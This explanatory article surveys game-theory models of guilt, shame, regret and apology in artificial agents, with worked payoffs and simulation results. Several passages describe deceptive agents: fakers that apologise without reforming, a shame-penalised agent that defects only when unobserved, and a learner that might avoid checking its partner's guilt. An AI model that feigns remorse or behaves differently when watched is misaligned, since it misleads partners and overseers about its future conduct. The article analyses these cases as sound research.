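# Do functional analogues of guilt and regret make learning agents more cooperative or safer?

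## What guilt, shame, regret and apology mean in an artificial agent

Guilt, shame, regret and apology help people get along after one of them has done wrong. Researchers in computer science, economics and philosophy have put mechanisms with the same names into artificial agents, which are programs that choose actions and often learn from the results. Guilt in such an agent may be a number that goes up after a harmful act, or a penalty on the agent's score. An apology may be a message or a payment. Such a mechanism is called a *functional analogue* of an emotion because it plays the part in the agent's behaviour that the emotion plays in a person's. The term does not imply that the agent feels anything. Researchers hope these agents will cooperate better with each other and with people. Some also hope the agents will be safer, which is a separate goal.

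Suppose two programs, A and B, share a server. In each round, a program can use half the capacity or grab all of it. If both share, each finishes two jobs. If one grabs while the other shares, the grabber finishes three jobs and the sharer none. If both grab, they interfere with each other and finish one job each. A and B have been sharing for some time when A misreads an old message and grabs everything. A's next move depends on how its designers built it.

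With a guilt mechanism, A registers that its own act made B lose two jobs, and it incurs a penalty whether or not anyone noticed. The penalty could be, for example, a deduction from A's score or a counter that A can lower only by giving something up. It continues until A shares again or makes amends.

Shame needs an audience. Suppose a third program keeps a public log of who shares, and A loses points when the log shows it grabbing. A can avoid the penalty by sharing or by grabbing only when the log is off, and the penalty alone gives it no reason to prefer sharing.

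A finished three jobs by grabbing and would have finished two by sharing, so it has nothing to regret. A regret rule based only on this round will therefore make A more likely to grab next time. Regret favours sharing only if the comparison includes later rounds, when B may retaliate.

An apology is a message in which A admits the grab to B and signals that it will share from now on. A may also offer some spare capacity as compensation. Sending the message does not itself change A, so its effect depends on B, which has to decide whether to go back to sharing.

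| Mechanism | Trigger | Change inside the agent | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Its own harm to another, or its breach of a norm | A cost, or a higher guilt level | Repair and a return to cooperation |
| Shame | Others see it fall short | A cost that depends on exposure | Improvement, or hiding |
| Regret | Another choice of its own would have paid more | More weight on the choice it passed up | Whatever would have paid more, kind or unkind |
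| Apology | A wrong against a partner | None required | A message or payment that admits the wrong and signals better conduct |

The distinction between guilt and shame comes from psychology. *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) summarises the literature as linking guilt to transgressions and an urge to repair, and shame to shortcomings and withdrawal. *The Role of Self-Blaming Moral Emotions in Major Depression* (Pulcu, Zahn and Elliott, 2013) describes guilt as the more private of the two. In one experiment it reviews, people rated guilt as most relevant to moral transgressions that nobody witnessed, and gave their highest shame ratings to social transgressions in front of others. People often feel both at once, which makes the two hard to study separately. In an artificial agent, a programmer can separate them by making one penalty depend on harm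 and another on exposure.

### What "functional" claims

A functional claim describes what triggers a mechanism and how that mechanism then affects the agent's behaviour. In *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor (2019) explains why mathematical models of the evolution of guilt can support only claims of this kind. Evolution acts on what an organism does, and its inner organisation matters only so far as it shapes behaviour. A model may show that evolution favours altruism under some conditions, but O'Connor points out that any psychological trait that produces altruism would then do equally well. To link the model to guilt, a researcher needs separate evidence that guilt causes such behaviour in humans.

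In *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018) treat "guilt-prone" agents as following a behavioural strategy, and their model does not represent emotion. A penalty that a programmer labels "guilt" has the same effect as an equal penalty labelled "tax". Researchers have to run the agent to find out whether the penalty affects its behaviour as guilt affects people's.

Human guilt also acts at more than one moment. Rosenstock and O'Connor distinguish the anticipation of guilt, which prevents transgressions, from the experience of guilt, which leads to apologies, gifts and even self-punishment. Anticipation would not have helped A, which never meant to grab the server. If A had been tempted, a penalty known in advance could have changed its choice. Grabbing from a sharer brings three points and sharing brings two, so any penalty above one point makes sharing the better option.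 After the act, what matters is whether A stops, repairs the damage and gets B to cooperate again. A mechanism can succeed at deterrence and fail at repair, or the reverse. A penalty on every grab may deter A but still leave B two jobs short. An apology that loses A no points won't prevent a grab, though it may still save the partnership. People who express guilt also tend to be forgiven and punished less, which gives an agent a motive to fake it.

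### The games

The server is a *prisoner's dilemma*, the game that most of this research uses. The name comes from a story about two prisoners, each of whom can betray the other for a lighter sentence. Sharing is "cooperating" and grabbing is "defecting". The payoffs are T, the temptation, for defecting on a cooperator (3 here); R, the reward for mutual cooperation (2); P, the punishment for mutual defection (1); and S, the sucker's payoff, for cooperating with a defector (0). Any numbers with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma. Here, defecting earns one point more than cooperating whatever the partner does, so two self-interested agents end up with one point each when they could have had two. Mutual defection is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

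Repeating the game can support cooperation because agents can respond to each other's earlier moves. In Rosenstock and O'Connor's version, the game continues after each round with a fixed probability n, so it lasts 1/(1 − n) rounds on average, or 20 rounds when n = 0.95. Researchers usually also require that 2R > T + S (here 4 > 3), since otherwise two players would do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating. Two of the best-known strategies are *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, and *grim trigger*, which cooperates until the partner defects and then always defects.

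Grim trigger and tit-for-tat both cope badly with accidental defections. Suppose two grim-trigger players play 20 rounds and one defects by mistake in the first, getting 3 points while its partner gets 0. In the second round the partner retaliates and the scores reverse, and from the third round on both defect. Each ends with 21 points, when cooperating throughout would have given them 40. After the same mistake, two tit-for-tat players would take turns defecting and end with 30 each. If the offender could restore cooperation at once with an apology that took c points off its score, and made no further mistakes, it would finish with 41 − c. Even a fairly large deduction would then be worth accepting, at least for an agent that intends to cooperate afterwards.

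Some studies use the payoffs 2, 1, 0 and −1, which come from the *donation game*. In this game, a player who cooperates loses c points and the partner gains b points, so T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Here b = 2 and c = 1. Each payoff is one point lower than in the game above. The gaps between payoffs are the same, so a guilt penalty of a given size matters equally in both versions, but their total scores are not comparable.

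The *stag hunt* is a milder problem than the prisoner's dilemma. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or either can go after a hare alone. Swapping the two highest payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma produces a game of this type, in which hunting the stag together brings 3 each and abandoning a partner for a hare brings 2. An agent that expects its partner to cooperate does best to cooperate too, but doubt or a passing temptation may still lead it to defect. Rosenstock and O'Connor suggest that anticipated guilt could keep it cooperating in those cases. Preventing defection through guilt is much harder in the prisoner's dilemma, where agents always have an incentive to defect.

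### How behaviour changes

Agents in *evolutionary game theory* need not be clever. Each plays a fixed strategy, and strategies with higher payoffs become more common. The models of Cimpeanu and colleagues use a standard imitation rule, in which an agent compares its payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(f_other − f_own))). Here f is payoff and β sets how strongly the payoff difference affects copying. At β = 1, their main setting, the chance of copying is 50% when payoffs are equal, 73% when the other agent's payoff is one point higher and 88% when it is two points higher. Occasional random switches bring back strategies that have died out. Modellers look for an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, which a few agents playing something else cannot invade once everyone plays it. In the repeated game with mistakes that Rosenstock and O’Connor study,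 unconditional defection is always stable and unconditional cooperation never is. A guilt-prone strategy can therefore be at best one of several possible end points, so its modellers have to ask how likely a population is to reach it.

A *reinforcement learner* changes during its own lifetime. It tries actions, receives a number after each (the reward), and shifts towards actions that brought more. A simple learner keeps an estimate of what each action is worth and moves it part of the way towards each new result. If it expected 2 from cooperating, got 0 and moves a tenth of the way, it now expects 1.8. Most learners also count future rewards, at a discount, and so can learn that defecting now leads to retaliation later. Designers can add a term to the reward, which is called *reward shaping*. If an agent loses two points each time it defects on a cooperator, the temptation payoff drops from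 3 to 1. An evolutionary modeller writes the guilty strategy by hand and tests whether it spreads, whereas the designer of a learner writes only the penalty and then observes what the agent learns to do, which may be to hide if the penalty is for shame.

### Evidence from people

The biologist Robert Trivers speculated in 1971 that guilt evolved because it makes defection less attractive. Ketelaar and Au (2003) tested the link between guilt and cooperation in experiments that later modellers often cite. Participants first played 40 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, which showed who tended to cooperate. Some then wrote about an event that had made them feel guilty and others about a normal day, and everyone played 40 more rounds. *Exploring the impact of positive and negative emotions on cooperative behaviour* (Kjell and Thompson, 2013) reports that guilt made the uncooperative players more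 cooperative, but only in the first ten rounds after the writing task, and did not change how the cooperative ones played.

In a second study, the guilt came from the game itself. Players bargained in an ultimatum game, where one proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept the offer or reject it and leave both with nothing. Pulcu and colleagues report that players who felt guilty about an unfair offer later made higher offers to the same partner.

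De Hooge, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2007) tested shame as well as guilt. They had 142 students write about a guilty experience, a shameful one or a regular weekday, and then play a single round with a stranger. Each player had ten coins, each worth €0.50 if kept and €1 to the other player if given away. When both players either keep or give all their coins, the payoffs match the dilemma above at five euros a point. Each gets €10 if both give and €5 if both keep, and if only one gives, the giver gets nothing and the other gets €15. A separate questionnaire classed some students as self-interested. In that group, those who had written about guilt gave 6.0 coins on average, compared with 3.4 after the weekday essay and 3.0 after the shame essay. Students with a cooperative disposition gave about five coins in every condition. A second experiment, with 151 students and a questionnaire about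 everyday helping, produced the same pattern.

These groups are small (fewer than 30 self-interested students per condition in the coin game), and the result has not always replicated. When Kjell and Thompson had 95 people play ten rounds against a tit-for-tat program, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the guilt essay had no significant overall effect, although there was a hint of one in the first round. Participants' existing disposition did predict cooperation. Kjell and Thompson mention publication bias as a possible reason for the earlier findings. Their result may also differ because their participants' guilt came from a memory unrelated to the game. The source of the emotion does seem to matter, since they cite later experiments in which shame increased cooperation when it arose from the situation at hand but not when it came from elsewhere. *Guilty repair sustains cooperation, angry retaliation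 destroys it* is consistent with this. In its repeated game about shared household electricity use, guilt repaired cooperation, while anger led to retaliation and more defection. The human evidence is therefore better for guilt about something one has just done to a partner than for a general guilty mood, and a mechanism that reacts to an agent's own defection resembles the better-supported kind.

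### Four tests

Suppose A now has one of these mechanisms. Testing whether it raises cooperation requires running A with and without it and comparing how often the two programs share. The mechanism may restore sharing without correcting the error that led to a grab. If A still misreads old messages, it will grab the server again before long. The mechanism can also leave A open to exploitation. If A loses more than one point for every grab, whatever B does, it will go on sharing with a B that always grabs, finishing no jobs while B finishes three. Finally, the mechanism can mislead. If A apologises after every grab and then grabs again, it gives B, and any person who reads the messages, a false idea of what it will do next.

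The first of these questions is about cooperation, and the other three are about safety. An agent that does well on the first won't necessarily do well on the others. Cooperation between agents can itself do harm. For example, two bidding programs with a strong guilt penalty for undercutting each other would cooperate very well, and their customers would pay higher prices as a result.

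## Guilt as a cost an agent imposes on itself

A strategy with guilt seems to be at a disadvantage against the same strategy without it, because an agent that penalizes itself for defecting lowers its own score, and agents with low scores attract few imitators. *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2017) uses an evolutionary model to study when guilt dies out. It did so when agents penalized themselves for every defection, regardless of what their partners did, but it could spread when they penalized themselves only if the partner had cooperated or had also shown guilt.

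### The counter and the five strategies

Every agent in the model has a guilt level, g, and a threshold, G. The level starts at zero and rises by one each time the agent defects. Once g passes G, the agent can lower it by one by paying a guilt cost, γ. Pereira and colleagues interpret the payment as a sincere apology, or as self-punishment if the agent has no way to apologise. The payment is deducted from the agent's score, and the partner gains nothing from it. The counter and threshold build on Ronald Arkin's design for battlefield robots, in which enough accumulated guilt blocks further use of weapons.

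The main analysis uses only two thresholds. An agent with G = ∞ never pays, and an agent with G = 0 reacts to its first defection. Agents also differ in what they play and in whether guilt changes it, which gives five strategies (the paper's labels are in brackets):

- The *cooperator* (C) always cooperates and has no guilt.
- The *plain defector* (D) always defects and has no guilt.
- The *guilt-prone cooperator* (CGC) always cooperates, and would pay if it ever defected.
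- The *paying defector* (DGD) pays γ after defecting and then defects again.
- The *reformer* (DGC) defects in the first round, pays γ once and cooperates from then on.

Every reformer makes that first defection deliberately. No agent in this model defects by accident, so the guilt-prone cooperator never has a defection to punish itself for and behaves exactly like an ordinary cooperator. Guilt can therefore affect cooperation only through the reformer.

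Pereira and colleagues ran the model with two kinds of guilt. *Non-social guilt* follows every defection, whatever the partner does. *Social guilt* follows a defection only if the partner cooperated, or defected and then visibly penalized itself. An agent with social guilt therefore does not penalize itself for defecting against an unrepentant defector, and it keeps defecting.

### Ten rounds with each partner

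This example again uses the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, so T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. The game lasts ten rounds, and γ is 1.1.

Suppose a reformer with non-social guilt meets a plain defector. Both defect in the first round and get nothing. The reformer then deducts 1.1 points from its own score out of guilt and cooperates for the remaining nine rounds, losing a point in each. It ends with −10.1 points, or −1.01 per round. The defector gains two points in each of those nine rounds and averages 1.8. If the reformer has social guilt instead, it detects no guilt in the defector, so it deducts nothing and keeps defecting, and both agents get 0.

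Two reformers also defect on each other in the first round, and each loses 1.1 points. They then cooperate for nine rounds, so each finishes with 7.9 points, or 0.79 per round. Two cooperators would have averaged 1 point per round.

| Encounter | Non-social guilt | Social guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Reformer and plain defector | −1.01 and 1.80 | 0 and 0 |
| Reformer and paying defector | −1.01 and 0.70 | −1.01 and 0.70 |
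| Reformer and cooperator | 0.99 and 0.80 | 0.99 and 0.80 |
| Two reformers | 0.79 each | 0.79 each |
| Two paying defectors | −1.10 each | −1.10 each |
| Two plain defectors | 0 each | 0 each |

For the reformer, the two kinds of guilt differ only in the first row, but that difference decides the outcome. With non-social guilt, a reformer scores lower than a plain defector whether its partner is a defector (−1.01 compared with 0) or another reformer (0.79 compared with 1.8). Even with no guilt cost (γ = 0), the reformer would average −0.9 and 0.9 in those two encounters, still below the defector's 0 and 1.8. Most of its loss comes from the nine rounds of unreturned cooperation. In the simulations, plain defectors took over completely at each of the three guilt costs shown (0.5, 1.1 and 10).

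With social guilt, the outcome depends on γ. The simulation has 100 agents, which copy each other by the imitation rule described earlier with β = 1. New strategies appear so rarely that each one either dies out or takes over before the next arrives. The population therefore moves between uniform states, and the result is the share of time it spends in each. At γ = 1.1, it consists of reformers 67% of the time, plain defectors 30%, each kind of cooperator about 2%, and paying defectors almost never. Reformers cooperate with each other in nine rounds out of ten, so overall cooperation is about 64%. At γ = 0.5, the population consists of plain defectors 72% of the time, reformers 15% and paying defectors 14%. At γ = 10, there are only plain defectors.

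### Why the cost must be neither small nor large

Guilt fails when its cost, γ, is small, because paying defectors can exploit reformers with social guilt. A paying defector pays the cost after defecting but keeps defecting. The reformer responds to that payment by paying too and cooperating for the rest of the game. The paying defector averages 1.8 − γ, which is 1.3 at γ = 0.5, compared with the 0.85 that two reformers earn from each other. Pereira and colleagues liken such a small payment to pretending to feel guilty.

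They work out the limits on γ with a test called *risk dominance*. Write π(A,B) for what strategy A earns against strategy B. A is risk-dominant over B if

π(A,A) + π(A,B) > π(B,A) + π(B,B),

which means roughly that A does better in a population split evenly between the two. In a large population, a single A is then more likely to take over a population of Bs than a single B is to take over a population of As. With Ω standing for the number of rounds, reformers with social guilt are risk-dominant over both kinds of defector if

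(T + P − R − S)/2 < γ < (Ω − 1)(R − P).

In the donation game this becomes c < γ < (Ω − 1)(b − c), or 1 < γ < 9 in the example. Below the lower limit, defectors who incur the guilt cost lose less to it than they save by defecting, so they can continue. The upper limit is what a reformer gains from the nine cooperative rounds, so a higher guilt cost would leave two reformers worse off than two plain defectors.

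These limits are much wider than the range that works in practice. In the simulations with b = 2 and c = 1, reformers were the most common strategy only when γ was between about 1.0 and 1.5. With b = 4, they were the most common up to about 5, although the formula allows values up to 27. The formula covers only contests with defectors, but reformers also compete with cooperators, which never incur the guilt penalty. Once γ exceeds c, cooperators have the advantage. At γ = 1.1 the advantage is 0.01 per round, and a lone cooperator takes over a population of reformers 1.6% of the time, compared with 1% for a newcomer with no advantage. At γ = 4 the advantage is 0.3 per round and the chance is about 26%. A lone plain defector then takes over a population of cooperators 63% of the time, and a lone reformer has only about a 7% chance of taking the population back. A large guilt penalty can therefore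 let defectors in, even though reformers beat defectors in direct contests.

Pereira and colleagues also tried thresholds above zero. A reformer with threshold G defects G + 1 times before it imposes the guilt cost on itself. This leaves fewer rounds to recover the cost, so the upper limit on γ falls to (Ω − G − 1)(R − P). In a ten-round game with G = 5, γ must lie between 1 and 4. With G = 8, no value works. Reformers stayed common over a range of intermediate thresholds, but those with higher thresholds cooperated less because they defected for more of the game. Cooperation was highest at the lowest threshold where reformers were close to their highest frequency. Guilt is easier to sustain in longer games because incurring the cost once leads to more rounds of cooperation.

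### Paying to observe the partner

An agent with social guilt has to find out whether its partner is guilty, and the 2017 model attaches no cost to this. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2025) adds an observation cost, γs, for the effort of reading the partner and signalling the agent's own state. The article appeared in the *Journal of the Royal Society Interface* in July 2025 and developed the 2023 preprint by Cimpeanu and colleagues. It also puts social and non-social guilt into the same population, where they can compete. The six strategies are cooperators, plain defectors, and social and non-social forms of both reformers and paying defectors. The article omits guilt-prone cooperators because they never differ from ordinary ones.

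The social reformer must meet three conditions to be risk-dominant over every strategy that never stops defecting. The last column shows these conditions for ten rounds with b = 2, c = 1 and an observation cost of 0.1.

| Rival of the social reformer | Condition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Social paying defector | γ + γs > c | γ > 0.9 |
| Non-social paying defector | (Ω − 1)γ − γs > (Ω − 1)c | γ > 1.01 |
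| Plain defector | γ + (Ω + 1)γs < (Ω − 1)(b − c) | γ < 7.9 |

A workable guilt cost therefore lies between about 1.01 and 7.9. The observation cost barely affects the lower limit but strongly affects the upper one, because a social reformer incurs it once with a partner of its own kind and in every round with a plain defector. The comparison thus counts the observation cost eleven times, which gives the factor Ω + 1. If γs rises to 0.5, the range shrinks to between about 1.06 and 3.5, and at about 0.72 no workable guilt cost remains.

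Observing partners also creates a problem that could not appear in the 2017 model. A population of social reformers has no plain defectors to guard against, so observation brings no benefit. A non-social reformer behaves the same way without losing payoff to observation. With γ = 1.1 and γs = 0.1, it earns 0.79 per round when everyone else earns 0.78, and for any γs above zero it is risk-dominant over the social reformer. Once non-social reformers take over, a plain defector can exploit all of them and spreads quickly. Social reformers can then return, because plain defectors earn 0 from each other, while social reformers earn 0.78 from each other and lose only 0.1 per round to a defector. The population can cycle indefinitely from social guilt to non-social guilt to defection and back.

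In a *well-mixed* population, where every agent plays with every other, the simulations match this analysis. Social guilt does well only if the observation cost is low, and it peaks when γ is close to c. At higher guilt costs, plain defectors dominate even though social reformers are still risk-dominant over them, because unconditional cooperators again let defectors invade. Non-social guilt does not evolve at all.

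### Why clusters protect guilt-prone agents

Because real agents rarely deal with everybody, Cimpeanu and colleagues repeated the simulations on two networks in which agents play only with their neighbours and copy only from them. One is a *square lattice*, a 30-by-30 grid whose edges join up so that all 900 agents have four neighbours. The other is a *scale-free network* of 1,000 agents, built by adding agents one at a time, with each newcomer more likely to link to agents that already have many links. Its agents also have four neighbours on average, but a few hubs have far more. Every run started with the six strategies in equal proportions and lasted a million steps.

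On the lattice with b = 2 and an observation cost of 0 or 0.1, social reformers dominated for guilt costs between about 1 and 8. This is nearly the whole range that the risk-dominance conditions allow, whereas in the well-mixed population social reformers did well only near the bottom of that range. With b = 4, unconditional cooperators dominated over much of the range, and social reformers dominated only when the guilt cost was high. Non-social reformers, which could not survive in the well-mixed population, survived in some numbers on the lattice at intermediate guilt costs when the observation cost was 0.1 or more.

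An agent's location can protect it. Suppose that non-social reformers fill one half of the grid and plain defectors the other half, with a straight border between them. A reformer on the border has three reformers and one defector as neighbours. The defector facing it has one reformer to exploit and three defectors from which it gets nothing. In the simulations, an agent's success is the sum of its payoffs with all its neighbours. With b = 2 and γ = 1.1, the reformer gets 3 × 0.79 − 1.01 = 1.36 and the defector gets 1.8, so the defectors tend to advance. With b = 4, two reformers playing each other earn 2.59 each per round, so the border reformer gets 6.76, while the defector gets 3.6 from the one reformer it can exploit. If the defector compares itself with that reformer, it will switch with a probability of 96%. In a well-mixed population with the same payoffs, the defector would earn more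 than a reformer whatever the mixture, because it could exploit every reformer.

Social reformers are even safer on the border. With b = 2, γ = 1.1 and γs = 0.1, each gets 2.24 and the defector gets nothing. But unconditional cooperators also benefit from clustering. At b = 4, a cooperator in the border position would get 8, more than the guilty reformer's 6.76. Some of the cooperation on networks is therefore due to the network and would occur without guilt, which matters when interpreting the results for b = 4.

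On scale-free networks, results for b = 2 were similar to those on the lattice, with slightly less cooperation when the observation cost was 0.5. With b = 4, cooperation was higher than on the lattice for a wide range of observation and guilt costs. Cimpeanu and colleagues attribute this increase to non-social guilt, which became abundant almost everywhere. Earlier work had shown that cooperators can gather around hubs in such networks, and in these simulations guilt-prone agents likewise survived in communities with each other and with unconditional cooperators. When the observation cost was low, social guilt persisted even at very high guilt costs.

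This protection depends on agents keeping the same few neighbours. Warehouse robots that always work with the robots next to them might qualify. An agent that trades with strangers on the internet is closer to the well-mixed case, in which non-social guilt disappears.

### Guilt as a design

These results have led to proposals for building guilt into machines. In *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, Han (2022) suggests that future artificial moral agents could include guilt to align their behaviour with human expectations. The models support the narrower claim that certain guilty strategies can compete successfully with certain rivals, and this result depends heavily on the choice of rivals.

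Tit-for-tat, for example, is missing from both models. Against a plain defector in the ten-round game, it would lose one point in the first round and nothing afterwards, averaging −0.1 while the defector averaged 0.2. Two tit-for-tat players would average 1, more than two reformers, without any guilt cost. By the same risk-dominance test, tit-for-tat easily beats plain defection (0.9 against 0.2). Social guilt, like tit-for-tat, makes cooperation depend on the partner. The models thus compare guilt with having no conditional strategy at all, and don't show what it would add for a designer who could simply install tit-for-tat. Guilt might help agents recover from mistakes, which tit-for-tat handles badly, but the models cannot test this because they contain no mistakes. Program A in the opening example, which cooperated until it misread a message, corresponds to the guilt-prone cooperator,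 the one strategy whose guilt is never triggered. The agents also never misread a partner's guilt. Rosenstock and O'Connor's model does include errors and is better suited to questions about repair.

The other large assumption Pereira and colleagues make is that the payment is an honest signal, so an agent can show guilt only by actually losing γ. If a defector could display guilt for free, a social reformer would pay, cooperate and average −1.01, while the defector would average 1.8. These are the same figures as for non-social guilt against a plain defector, and they lead to the same collapse. Social guilt therefore protects an agent only as far as the agent can verify its partner's cost, a weakness that fake apologies exploit. Even when payments are honest, social guilt protects the population but not every member. At γ = 1.1, a reformer that meets a paying defector still loses 1.01 per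 round and keeps cooperating until the game ends.

It is hard to say what would count as a verifiable cost of guilt for present-day AI systems. In Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?*, Sarita Rosenstock asks what could serve as such a cost other than real money, and points out that for a chatbot, "it's basically free for it to say I'm sorry." Rosenstock also warns against drawing strong conclusions from a single simulation, but values the work for mapping where guilt can and cannot last.

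Social guilt would also be hard to program because its trigger is circular. When two social reformers both defect in the first round, each should feel guilty only if the other does, so if both wait for a signal, neither will send one. The models avoid this deadlock by assuming that two such agents recognise each other and both incur the guilt penalty. A companion paper, *Evolutionary Game Theory Modelling of Guilt* (Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2017), mentions avoiding eye contact and frowning as signs of guilt in people. Software would need an equivalent sign that it shows before it knows how the partner will respond, and that a defector cannot easily copy.

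Making guilt conditional on the partner also has a drawback for safety. An agent with social guilt does not penalize itself for defecting against someone who has defected without showing guilt. This keeps hardened defectors from exploiting it, but the agent would treat a person the same way if they had made an honest mistake and it could not detect their regret. Non-social guilt would restrain the agent in that case, but defectors can exploit agents that have it. The network model has no intermediate option, partly because its agents' guilt thresholds are either zero or infinite. The 2017 model includes intermediate thresholds, but all agents with guilt share the same one, and Pereira and colleagues leave populations with mixed thresholds to future work.

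Finally, no agent in these models learns from its own experience. Han notes that players in the group's models can change strategy only at the end of a generation. A reinforcement learner with a guilt penalty would instead adjust its behaviour to reduce the penalty, perhaps by not looking at its partner's guilt, so the results are little help in predicting what it would do. They may be more relevant to the companies that run agents. A designer can install guilt without waiting for it to evolve, but operators can also replace a guilty agent with a more profitable one. If they imitate whichever competitor earns most, the models' copying rule describes the market fairly well, and the guilt cost would matter only if it reduced an operator's earnings. If γ is only a number inside the program, a paying defector makes a real profit of 1.8 per round from every reformer it meets, which gives other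 operators a strong reason to copy it.

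## Apology and forgiveness after mistakes

Rosenstock and O'Connor add accidents, which those guilt models lack. In each round of their repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player has a probability a of doing the opposite of what it intended. When a is 0.01, about a third of 20-round games contain a slip, and a single slip locks two grim-trigger players into mutual defection. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and games that last 20 rounds on average, two grim-trigger players earn about 35 points each, compared with almost 40 if they could recover from every slip.

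Cooperation can recover after a mistake if the offender apologises before the next round and the victim forgives by continuing to cooperate. Both are needed, since an apology is useless with a partner that never forgives, and an agent that forgives everything has no defence against a partner that defects on purpose. Rosenstock and O'Connor treat the two as one strategy and leave open how evolution might have linked them, but a designer can build both into an agent directly.

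Their population contains five strategies. Unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and grim-trigger players never apologise. The other two strategies do:

- The *guilt-prone* agent plays grim trigger, but it apologises after defecting and goes on cooperating with a partner that apologises.
- The *faker* always defects and apologises every time.

A guilt-prone agent's apology always works, while a faker's works with probability p. Once an apology fails, a guilt-prone partner defects for the rest of the game. With each apology, a guilt-prone agent loses c points and a faker loses d points, which nobody receives. Usually c and d are equal, but d can be higher if partners demand more from an agent that seems insincere.

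### Why the same cost weighs more on a faker

Suppose the game lasts 20 rounds and an apology takes c points from any agent that makes one. An agent that defects by mistake in the first round finishes with 41 − c points if an apology restores cooperation, but with 21 if grim-trigger retaliation follows. This one apology would therefore be worth up to 20 points to the agent.

A faker gets 3 points in the first round. If its apology works, it gets 3 points in the second round too, instead of 1. The apology therefore gains the faker at most 2 points, and it must then apologize again immediately. If all its apologies work, it collects 60 points, minus the points deducted for 20 apologies.

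| Cost of each apology | Cooperative agent that slipped once | Faker that partners always believe | Faker whose apologies work 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 60 | 37.6 |
| 0.4 | 40.6 | 52 | 29.6 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 17.6 |
| 1.5 | 39.5 | 30 | 7.6 |

If partners believe every fake apology, faking earns less than cooperating only when an apology costs more than one point, which is T − R, the amount a player gains by defecting on a cooperator. If partners reject one fake in ten, faking earns less even when apologies are free, because the first rejection ends the exploitation. On average, the faker exploits its partner for fewer than nine of the 20 rounds.

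### When guilty apology evolves

Guilt-prone play can be evolutionarily stable in this model, and unconditional defection always is. Grim trigger is also stable, but only if apologizing lowers a player's payoff. Under that condition, faking is never stable, because unconditional defectors avoid the loss. If fakers invade a guilt-prone population, defectors eventually replace them and cooperation disappears.

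The length of the game matters a lot in the model's payoff formulas. Suppose that a is 0.01 and fakes work 95% of the time. In games that average 10 rounds, guilt-prone agents can keep fakers out only if apologizers must give up more than about 0.38 points. At 20 rounds, 0.03 points is enough, and at 100 rounds apologizers don't need to give up any. Longer games give partners more chances to catch a faker and agents that recover from a slip more rounds of cooperation. But if fakes never fail, apologizers have to give up more than one point however long the game is.

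Rosenstock and O'Connor ran 10,000 simulations to find out how often a population reaches the guilt-prone state. Each began with a random mixture of cooperators, defectors, guilt-prone agents and fakers, with n, the probability of another round, at 0.95 and a at 0.01. More successful strategies grew until the population was heading for either all guilt-prone agents or all defectors. Of the apology costs they tried, the guilt-prone strategy won most often at 0.4 when fake apologies worked 95% of the time, and at 0.2 when they worked 90% of the time. When fakes worked less often than that, any cost made guilt-prone play less likely to evolve, because fakers were already doing badly and the cost only hurt honest agents. Raising the cost for fakers alone always made guilt-prone play more likely to evolve.

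The simulations may exaggerate how much honest agents lose by apologising. In the payoff formulas, a guilt-prone agent loses points each time it defects, even in retaliation, so it loses points in almost every round against a plain defector. When each apology takes 0.4 points, the agent's expected total against a defector falls from 19.2 points to 11.7, while two defectors earn 20.2 each. In a population of just these two strategies, guilt-prone agents would need a share of about 33% before they could spread, compared with 5% if apologies took no points. A designer could avoid nearly all of this loss by having the agent apologise only for its mistakes.

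Apologies that take so few points from the offender also do little for safety. An accidental defection earns the offender 3 points instead of 2, so after giving up 0.4 points to apologise, it is still 0.6 points better off than if it had cooperated, while its partner is 2 points worse off. The apology saves the relationship but gives the offender no incentive to make fewer mistakes. Program A would gain from a bug that made it keep misreading messages, even after giving up 0.4 points for each apology.

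### A minimum price for apologies

An apology can also compensate the victim. Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015) study this kind of compensation in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*. They simulate 100 agents that play the donation game, in which a cooperator gives up 1 point to give its partner 2. Games last 10 rounds on average. Before the first round, an agent can propose an agreement to cooperate in every round. The proposer gives up 0.25 points, or the two players split this amount if both propose. A player that defects breaks the agreement and owes its partner 4 points. Each agent's strategy determines whether it proposes, accepts or refuses agreements, whether it cooperates under them, and how it plays without one.

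In a first set of simulations, agents could not apologise. The most successful strategies proposed an agreement, kept to it, and defected for the rest of the game once it broke down. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues call this revenge. It did better than leaving the game, and usually better than switching to tit-for-tat. Revenge also supported cooperation, which reached about 60% in the version where players always continued after a breakdown. But every mistake ended an agreement, even when both agents meant to cooperate.

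They then let offenders apologise by paying their partner an amount γ, after which the partner forgives them and the agreement continues. The results depended on whether γ was above or below the *sincerity threshold*, which is the cost of cooperating (here 1 point). A faker gains 2 points by defecting on a cooperator and then pays γ. If γ is 0.5, the faker keeps 1.5 points per round, more than the 1 point it would get from mutual cooperation, and its partner loses 0.5. If γ is 2, the faker keeps nothing, and its partner gets 1 point, the same as if both had cooperated.

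Below the threshold, agents that entered agreements, defected and apologised every time took over the population. Cooperation fell below the level reached with revenge and no apology. Above the threshold, the most successful agents cooperated, apologised for their mistakes and forgave partners that did the same. They did best when γ was between 1 point and the 4-point penalty for breaking the agreement. With an error rate of 10%, they remained dominant until γ reached about 7, when revenge became the better strategy again.

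The threshold equals T − R, the same one-point limit that applied to fakers whose apologies always worked. Apologies in Rosenstock and O'Connor's model can deduct fewer points than this only because partners reject some of the fakes. A deduction above the threshold also makes each accident leave the offender worse off than cooperating would have, by 1 point when γ is 2. This gives a learning agent a reason to reduce its errors, but agents in the simulations cannot do so because their error rate is fixed.

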